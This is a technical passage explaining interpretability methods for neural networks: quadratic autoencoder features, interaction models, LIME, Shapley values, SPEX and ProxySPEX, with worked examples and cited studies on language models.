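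In 2026, Dooms and colleagues extended the work to versions of Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters. They compared three kinds of feature: the squared match with a single direction, a sum of a few such squares, and an unrestricted quadratic function. The unrestricted features reconstructed best and the single squares worst. The examples are again suggestive. One feature arranged uses of "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol. Another was positive for "for" in "for example" and negative for other uses of "for".

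Comparing these autoencoders with ordinary ones takes some care, because a given error in the activation becomes a larger error in its products. If the activation and its reconstruction both have length one and the squared error between them is s, the squared error in the products is

2s − ½s²

An error of 0.1 therefore becomes 0.195. After this correction, the bilinear autoencoders had lower errors than the ordinary one in most layers. But the comparison still measures how well both kinds reconstruct products, which only the bilinear autoencoders were trained to do. The bilinear autoencoders also have no hard limit on how many features can be active. When Dooms and Gauderis imposed a limit, their autoencoder needed more than 500 active features to compete with the versions without one, while the ordinary autoencoder in their comparison used 50.

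### A better description, or how the network works?

Even if quadratic features won a fair comparison on reconstruction, that wouldn't show that the network multiplies features. Each of the three kinds of quadratic feature includes the simpler kinds as special cases, so the more flexible ones should fit better whatever the network does. We also can't tell from a shape how the network produced it or what later layers do with it. For example, a quadratic equation describes a circle exactly, but the next layer may use only the position along one axis.

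Multiplication is also hard to distinguish from other ways of detecting a combination. If features are always fully on or fully off, then z₁z₂, the smaller of z₁ and z₂, and ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1) all equal 1 when both features are on and 0 otherwise. They differ at intermediate strengths. For example, when both features are at one half, the product is 0.25, the smaller value is 0.5, and the ReLU gives 0. To tell these apart, a researcher could halve the star and coffee features in an early layer and measure how strongly the brand direction appears in a later one.

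Another test is to remove the interaction but keep the separate features. If this makes the model's predictions about Starbucks worse, and removing a random direction of the same size does not, the model uses the interaction. Both papers on bilinear autoencoders leave causal tests to future work.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, tested interactions between words in this way. Their prompts said that the time between two months, such as January and March, was the same as the time between a third month, such as May, and a month the model had to supply. They varied the three given months independently and used functional ANOVA to split the activation at the last token into main effects, pair interactions and a three-way interaction. Then they removed one part at a time and let the model finish.

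In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, all three pair interactions had an orderly geometry, arranged by the gap between the two months. Removing the interaction between the first two months sharply reduced accuracy around layers 15 to 17, and removing the three-way interaction did so in later layers. Removing either of the other two pair interactions made almost no difference, although their geometry was just as orderly, so geometry alone doesn't show whether the model uses an interaction. In later layers, keeping only the three-way interaction and the average activation made the model more accurate than when nothing was removed.

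The experiment shows that the model uses information about combinations of words, but it doesn't show that the model multiplies features. An interaction in functional ANOVA need not be a product, and a single feature for "two months later", added to the others, could carry the same information. Even when a sum of separate effects fits poorly, including a simple product may not help. In *The Illusion of Control* (2026), such a sum left more than half the variance in an encoding of text attributes unexplained, but adding an interaction term of rank 24 brought no reliable improvement.

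### The case for additive features

One argument that additive features are enough is that a large dictionary can include a feature for Starbucks as well as features for stars and coffee. Another is that PolySAE's products didn't reduce the reconstruction error. A longer list of simple features may also be easier to use than a shorter list with millions of possible interactions. The longer list would lose some information about how concepts relate, but researchers could look for those relations separately.

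In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested whether the effects of features on a model's output add up. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features in one layer, kept or removed random subsets of them, and measured the response. They fitted a predictive model to 256 subsets and tested it on 128 others. Across three language models and six tasks, a sum of individual effects predicted the ranking of the test subsets with an average correlation of 0.978. Adding terms for pairs of features raised this to 0.996.

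The choice of features contributed to this result. On subject-verb agreement in Mistral 7B, the additive model typically left about 2% of the variation unexplained with the autoencoder's features, compared with 12% with random directions spanning the same space. It did better with the autoencoder's features in all 18 combinations of model and task. But effects also tended to be closer to additive in later layers, where less computation remains to combine them, and the main experiments used layers in the second half of each network.

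Addition worked much less well for steering. Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 published steering directions to Llama 3.1 8B while it answered 1,400 exam questions. Summing the individual effects ranked the combinations with a correlation of 0.587, and including pairwise interactions raised this to 0.779. The pairwise model still left 39% of the variation unexplained. Interactions therefore seem to matter more when researchers steer a language model with several features at once than when they remove features it is already using. With 16 features, the pairwise model has 137 coefficients, compared with 17 for the additive model, but 137 is still few enough to estimate from experiments on the language model's behaviour.

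## Can a large model's behaviour be summarised by coefficients and interactions?

The experiments at the end of the last section turned off features inside a model and fitted a formula to the effects. Researchers can do the same with the words of a prompt, without needing the model's weights or activations. They hide some of the words, run the model and record its output. After enough runs, they can fit an interaction model that describes how the output depends on which words are present.

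### An exact formula for every masked version

A researcher can keep or mask each of the six words in the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", which gives 64 versions. The output measured for each version might be a classifier's score for positive sentiment. If the model writes text, the output is usually a measure of how likely the model is to repeat its answer to the full prompt when given the masked one.

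As the first section noted, exactly one multilinear formula, here with 64 coefficients, reproduces all the outputs, however the model works. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, prove this by building the formula. For each setting of the switches, they write a product that equals 1 at that setting and 0 at every other. They then multiply each product by the output for its setting and add up the results. For the farmer's four yields, this gives

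10(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) + 12x₁(1 − x₂) + 13(1 − x₁)x₂ + 20x₁x₂

which multiplies out to the familiar 10 + 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 5x₁x₂. The formula is unique because n switches give 2ⁿ outputs and 2ⁿ coefficients, and since the coefficients can reproduce any list of outputs, none of them is redundant. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) relies on the same fact in analysing methods that score a model's inputs.

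The result holds for every model, so it isn't evidence that language models are simple. A 1,000-word prompt has about 10³⁰¹ coefficients. A summary is useful only if a few coefficients account for most of the variation in the output and researchers can find them without running the model on every masked version of the prompt.

### LIME as a regression on masks

The simplest approach is to keep only the main effects. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, does this in four steps:

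1. Mask random selections of the words in one text, or grey out random patches of one image.
2. Run the model on each masked version and record its output.
3. Give each version a weight that falls as it becomes less similar to the original.
4. Use the lasso to choose a small number of words or patches, and fit their coefficients by weighted least squares.

Even a summary this short can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the largest coefficients included those on "Posting" and "Host", header words unrelated to religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The held-out accuracy did not reveal that the classifier would have failed on posts from anywhere else.

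Ribeiro and colleagues also describe what LIME can't capture. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of patches explains the label, because the colour is everywhere. If the output depends strongly on combinations of words, even for small changes to the original text, no linear summary is accurate. They suggest measuring how well the summary predicts the masked outputs and showing the result to the user. The coefficients can also change from run to run, because the masks are random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users of LIME not to overlook this kind of uncertainty.

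### How Shapley values share out an interaction

LIME weights the masks by a rule of thumb. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which instead uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The rule switches the inputs on one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each input the average change it causes in the model's output.

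In the farmer's table, the yields are 10 with neither treatment, 12 with water, 13 with fertiliser and 20 with both. There are two orders:

| Order | Change from water | Change from fertiliser |
|---|---|---|
| Water first | 2 | 8 |
| Fertiliser first | 7 | 3 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The two Shapley values add up to 10, the whole gain from 10 to 20. By themselves water adds 2 and fertiliser adds 3, so the rule has split the interaction of 5 evenly between them. The same thing happens with more inputs. In terms of the 0/1 coefficients, the Shapley value of the first of three inputs is

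φ₁ = b₁ + b₁₂/2 + b₁₃/2 + b₁₂₃/3

Each pair interaction is split two ways and each triple interaction three ways.

Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the model's output, an absent input must score zero, and an input's score must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination. They also show that a weighted regression on masks, like LIME's, produces these values with the right weights. With ten inputs, a mask that keeps one input, or all but one, gets 70 times the weight of a mask that keeps five. The masks that keep every input or none get infinite weight, so the regression must match the model's output on them exactly.

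For the farmer, this means fixing the constant at 10 and making the two coefficients add up to 10. The regression then finds the coefficients closest to the separate effects of 2 and 3. These effects add up to 5, which is 5 too few, so least squares adds 2.5 to each, again giving 4.5 and 5.5.

Someone who sees only these two values can't tell that there was an interaction. If water alone had raised the yield to 14.5 and fertiliser alone to 15.5, there would have been no interaction, but the values would have been the same.

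Interaction indices score pairs and larger groups of inputs separately, but they have to divide up the interactions of even larger groups. In the farmer's example with limed soil, the 0/1 coefficient for water and fertiliser was 5 and the triple coefficient was −10. The Shapley interaction index for the pair adds half of the triple coefficient to the 5 and gives 0. Banzhaf values, a common alternative to Shapley values, average an input's effect over all combinations of the others with equal weight. They give each member of a three-way interaction a quarter of it, where Shapley values give a third, so the scores need not add up to the output.

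### What single-word scores lose

In "Her acting never fails to impress", the words "never" and "fails" are negative separately and positive together. Suppose a classifier gives the scores below when the other four words stay visible. (The numbers are invented.)

| Visible words | Classifier's score | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| "never" | −1 | 2 |
| "fails" | −2 | 1 |
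| Both | 3 | 3 |

The exact formula is −x₁ − 2x₂ + 6x₁x₂. Splitting the 6 evenly gives "never" a Shapley value of 2 and "fails" a value of 1, so "fails" appears positive. The values sum to the correct score for the full sentence, but they predict that hiding "never" would leave a mildly positive review, when it actually leaves a negative one. Over the four versions of the sentence, the Shapley values have an R-squared of −0.29, which is worse than always guessing the average. The best additive formula, which has the same coefficients but a lower constant, reaches only 0.36.

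*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses this sentence as its main example. Methods that score single words gave positive scores to both "never" and "fails", and masking "never" turned the classifier's output from positive to negative.

### SPEX

Methods that estimate every interaction up to a given size have too many to fit as the number of inputs grows. A text of 1,000 words has about 8 trillion groups of five words. According to Kang and colleagues, earlier interaction methods could handle only about 20 inputs. SPEX can handle about 1,000, because it chooses its masks so that it can find the large interactions without estimating every one.

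SPEX uses the −1/+1 coding described earlier, in which the coefficients are Fourier coefficients. Suppose every mask either hides words 1 and 2 together or keeps them together. The two words' separate coefficients then have the same effect on the output, and a researcher can measure only their sum. This looks like a defect, but SPEX exploits it:

1. It draws eight random patterns of words and combines them in every possible way, which gives 256 masks. The outputs for these masks determine 256 sums, and each of the 2ⁿ coefficients falls into one of them.
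2. If only a few coefficients are large, many of the sums contain just one large coefficient. SPEX now has to work out which words it belongs to.
3. It repeats the 256 masks after flipping a chosen set of words, so that hidden words in the set become visible and visible ones become hidden. A coefficient changes sign if the flipped set contains an odd number of its words.
4. It does this with many different sets and decodes the words from the pattern of sign changes.
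5. It subtracts the coefficients it has found from the other sums. A sum that had two large coefficients may now have only one, so SPEX can decode that one too.

For example, suppose a sum contains one large coefficient, which belongs to one of seven words. To decode which word it is, we flip words 4, 5, 6 and 7, then words 2, 3, 6 and 7, then words 1, 3, 5 and 7. If the sign changes the first and third times but not the second, the coefficient must belong to word 5, the only word in the first and third sets but not the second. Three rounds of flips are enough to identify one word in seven, and ten are enough for one in 1,000.

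These sets can't always distinguish a pair from a single word. An interaction between words 5 and 6 would change sign the second and third times, just as word 3 would. SPEX therefore takes its sets from a BCH code, an error-correcting code developed for sending messages over noisy channels. The code can identify groups of up to about five words, even when some signs are wrong, which can happen because of the many small coefficients in each sum. SPEX runs the procedure with three different sets of random patterns, which takes roughly 40,000 runs of the model for 1,000 words.

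Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and on two question-answering datasets with Llama 3.2 3B. They measured faithfulness as the R-squared of the fitted formula on 10,000 new random masks. On long inputs, SPEX was up to about 20% more faithful than methods that score single words. On short inputs, where the older interaction methods were still feasible, it did about as well as the best of them.

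One of the datasets, HotpotQA, marks the sentences a person would need to answer each question. In an example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction that SPEX found consisted of the three marked sentences.

They also applied SPEX to GPT-4o mini, whose weights are not public. They gave it a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". This fits the researchers' suggestion that the model was responding to the familiar puzzle instead of the altered one, although one prompt can't establish that.

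SPEX fails if the output depends on many interactions of similar size. Some evidence suggests this is unusual. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) measured the interactions in 20 inputs for each combination of several language models and datasets, and found that a few were large and the vast majority were close to zero. But small interactions can add up. In 0/1 coding, 1,000 interactions with the same sign, each 1% as strong as the largest, would together contribute ten times as much as the largest to the output for the full text. The R-squared on new masks is therefore a better test of whether a few interactions are enough than the list of their sizes.

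### ProxySPEX and hierarchy

Explaining one output can take tens of thousands of model runs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) achieves the same faithfulness with about a tenth as many. The researchers run the language model on randomly masked copies of the input and train boosted trees to predict its outputs. They convert the trees into Fourier coefficients and keep the largest. In their examples, about 200 coefficients were as faithful as the full set.

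Trees suit this task if large interactions come with large coefficients on their parts. A tree that splits first on "never" and then on "fails" produces coefficients for both words and for the pair. But a tree chooses one split at a time, so it has trouble when the output is high if exactly one of two words is present. In that case, neither word helps the prediction on its own. In simulations, ProxySPEX did worse on functions without this hierarchy between interactions and their parts.

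This is the hierarchy principle from the section on many variables. Butler and colleagues tested whether language and vision models follow it, using 20 examples from each of two tasks, classifying reviews and matching images to captions. For each example, they listed the largest Fourier coefficients, each of which corresponds to a group of inputs. They then removed one input at a time from each group and checked whether the smaller group was also on the list. On average, more than 80% of the smaller groups were.

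That figure probably overstates the hierarchy. The average includes single words, which pass automatically if the constant is on the list. In the paper's own illustration, a list with the constant, inputs 1 and 2, and the pair of inputs 1 and 3 scores 87.5%, although the only interaction on it has just one of its two main effects. The coding also helps. An output that is 1 when two words are both present and 0 otherwise is a single product in 0/1 coding, with no main effects. In −1/+1 coding it becomes

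x₁x₂ = ¼(1 + z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂)

which has a perfect hierarchy. The 80% is a good reason to use trees to search for Fourier coefficients. It is weaker evidence that words which matter together also matter separately.

On four datasets whose inputs had between 60 and 512 pieces, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than the lasso with only main effects. ProxySPEX kept improving with more masks after the lasso had stopped. But it still takes a lot of computation. For a 256-word review, the tests used between 4,096 and 16,384 masks.

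### Attention heads as switches

The pieces can also be parts of the model instead of words. Butler and colleagues set the outputs of different combinations of attention heads to zero in three layers of Llama 3.1 8B and measured the model's accuracy on American history questions. They used ProxySPEX to choose which heads to keep, and repeated the experiment for early, middle and late layers. The pruned models were more accurate on new questions than models pruned using the lasso or the best of 5,000 random choices. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in accuracy in later layers than in earlier ones.

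Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, got useful results from a linear model with no interaction terms. They switched off random sets of attention heads in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, measured accuracy on a task, and fitted a lasso with one coefficient per head. Removing the five heads with the most negative coefficients lowered performance on the task by up to 60%, with little effect on unrelated tasks. The method needed up to 50 times fewer evaluations than testing the heads one by one.

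Both results can be right because they concern different amounts of pruning. Removing five heads leaves the network close to its normal state, where Bair and colleagues assume that effects roughly add up. Heavier pruning moves the network further from that state, and the effect of losing one head then depends more on which others have been removed. Bair and colleagues also found that keeping the heads important to a task and removing most of the others gave poor results. A short list of main effects can therefore identify some of the parts a task depends on but miss others.

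### A closer fit with trees

ProxySPEX reports the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the language model. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called ProxySHAP. Interaction indices are additive, so the index for the model equals the index for the trees plus the index for the trees' errors. ProxySHAP calculates the index for the trees exactly and estimates the index for the errors from the same masks. It also extracts interactions faster, because it visits each node of a tree once for each interaction, while the computation in ProxySPEX can quadruple with each extra level of the tree.

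Across 54 datasets of tables, text, images and graphs, ProxySHAP estimated interactions with lower error than ProxySPEX and the leading regression method, and it worked with more than 1,000 inputs. The correction for the trees' errors adds noise that grows quickly with the number of inputs and the size of the interactions, so Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs. For long texts, the accuracy of the estimates still depends on how well the trees approximate the model.

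### Which models have Shapley values that are easy to compute?

All these methods estimate coefficients from a sample of masks. For some models, calculating exact Shapley values doesn't require trying all 2ⁿ combinations. For example, the contribution formula in the first section gives them directly for a linear model with independent inputs.

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) extends the list to tensor trains, which store a large tensor as a chain of small ones. The paper shows that the weights in Shapley's rule can also be written as such a chain, so a computer can combine the model, the data distribution and the weights one link at a time. Decision trees, boosted trees, linear models and linear recurrent networks (which read a sequence step by step without a nonlinearity) can be converted into tensor trains.

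| Model | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|
| Linear models, trees and tree ensembles, linear recurrent networks, tensor trains | Efficient |
| Tensor networks of any shape | Hard in general |
| Ordinary neural networks | Hard in general |
| Networks with weights and activations of −1 or 1, few layers | Hard in general |
| Networks with weights and activations of −1 or 1, narrow layers | Efficient for a fixed width |

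"Hard" here means that no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case, and computer scientists doubt that one exists. Even a single neuron with a smooth S-shaped nonlinearity and yes-or-no inputs is hard in this sense.

The last two rows show that one hidden layer is enough to make the problem hard, but that the problem is manageable for a deep network if every layer is narrow. This is surprising, because people usually blame depth for making networks hard to interpret. The conversion that Marzouk and colleagues use takes time that grows exponentially with the width. If the base of that exponential is 3, a width of 10 contributes a factor of about 59,000, and a width of 100 contributes about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Language models have layers thousands of numbers wide, so the conversion is infeasible for them.

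The second row matters for the networks built from multiplications in the earlier sections, because they are also tensor networks. The hardness result means an exact polynomial form doesn't by itself make Shapley values easy to calculate. However, these are worst-case results about exact values, and sampling can still give good estimates.

### One input at a time

A formula fitted to the masked versions of one sentence describes only that sentence. The coefficient on "never" in the film review doesn't carry over to "I would never watch it again". The formula doesn't even cover small edits to the same sentence, such as replacing "never" with "rarely", because the switches can only hide words. The exact linear maps for a single prompt have the same limitation, although the formula covers far more versions of the prompt.

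Ribeiro and colleagues select a varied set of examples and show the user an explanation of each. This can reveal a recurring fault, such as reliance on the word "Posting", but it doesn't produce a general formula. Using attention heads as switches gives a more general summary, because the output is accuracy on a whole set of questions. The coefficients describe parts of the model instead of parts of one text, but they still depend on which questions are chosen.

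### Masked text and the choice of mask

The faithfulness score counts all 2³⁰⁰ masked versions of a 300-word review equally. Only one of these is the full review, and almost all of them hide between 120 and 180 words. A formula can have a high R-squared because it predicts how the model responds to text with about half the words missing, which nobody would normally give it.

LIME reduces the problem by giving more weight to masks close to the original, but this changes the coefficients. In the invented example, hiding "never" from the full sentence lowers the score by 5, and hiding "fails" lowers it by 4. A regression fitted only to these small changes gives coefficients of 5 and 4, while one that weights all four versions equally gives 2 and 1. Both pairs are correct averages, taken over different sets of sentences.

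Another reply is to test the formula on the full text. Butler and colleagues used their formula to choose words to remove from the full text, and removing them changed the model's output over 20% more than removing the words the lasso chose. This is better evidence than the R-squared that the interactions matter for the real input, though the shortened texts may still be unnatural. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, a 2026 audit of small decision models, reports that keeping only the highest-scoring words of a clinical description made the model more confident than the full description did. The paper attributes this to the removal of filler that had lowered the model's certainty, but the model may also treat a list of symptoms differently from a paragraph.

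Researchers also have to decide what to put in place of a hidden piece. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that most models can't accept a missing input, so SHAP averages the output over values the input might have had. For text, SPEX replaces hidden words with a marker for an unknown word. For images, SPEX blurs the hidden parts and LIME greys them out.

The choice of "off" value can create or remove an interaction. Suppose a model computes x₁x₂, and the input to explain is x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2. If "off" means 0, the output is 6 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, so the whole output is interaction. If "off" means 1, the output is 1 with both inputs off, 3 with only x₁ on, 2 with only x₂ on, and 6 with both on. The main effects are then 2 and 1, and the interaction is 2. If "off" means 3 for x₁, switching x₁ changes nothing, so there is no interaction.

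The interactions can change depending on what replaces the hidden pieces. This isn't necessarily an error, because each replacement compares the input with a different alternative. But a list of interactions is incomplete unless it states the replacement used. A cautious researcher would repeat the analysis with two or three replacements and rely on the interactions that appear every time.

### Matching the outputs without matching the mechanism

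Even a formula that predicts every masked output perfectly may describe a different process from the one inside the model. O'Donnell and Tan give the formula for a majority vote among three people, each voting −1 or 1:

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

A majority vote among three voters, each coded as +1 or −1, has a three-way interaction and no pair interactions. But a network could compute it without multiplying anything, by adding up the votes and checking whether the total is positive. Another network could check each pair of voters for agreement. Both networks give the same outputs, so they have the same coefficients, and no experiment that masks inputs can distinguish them.

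To learn about the mechanism, researchers have to intervene inside the model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 sparse-autoencoder features with the effects of changing those features directly. The correlation was about 0.26 for how much a feature mattered and close to zero for the direction of its effect. The weights of a linear classifier correlated better with direction, at 0.41. Researchers also have no agreed standard for such comparisons. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness to a model's reasoning as an open problem, because researchers can only measure it indirectly and different measures can give different results.

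Butler and colleagues present their method only as a way to find which combinations of inputs matter, before other methods examine how the model computes with them. That seems the right use for it, because if SPEX finds a strong interaction between "never" and "fails", a researcher can look for an attention head that carries information from one word to the other and test whether switching that head off removes the interaction.
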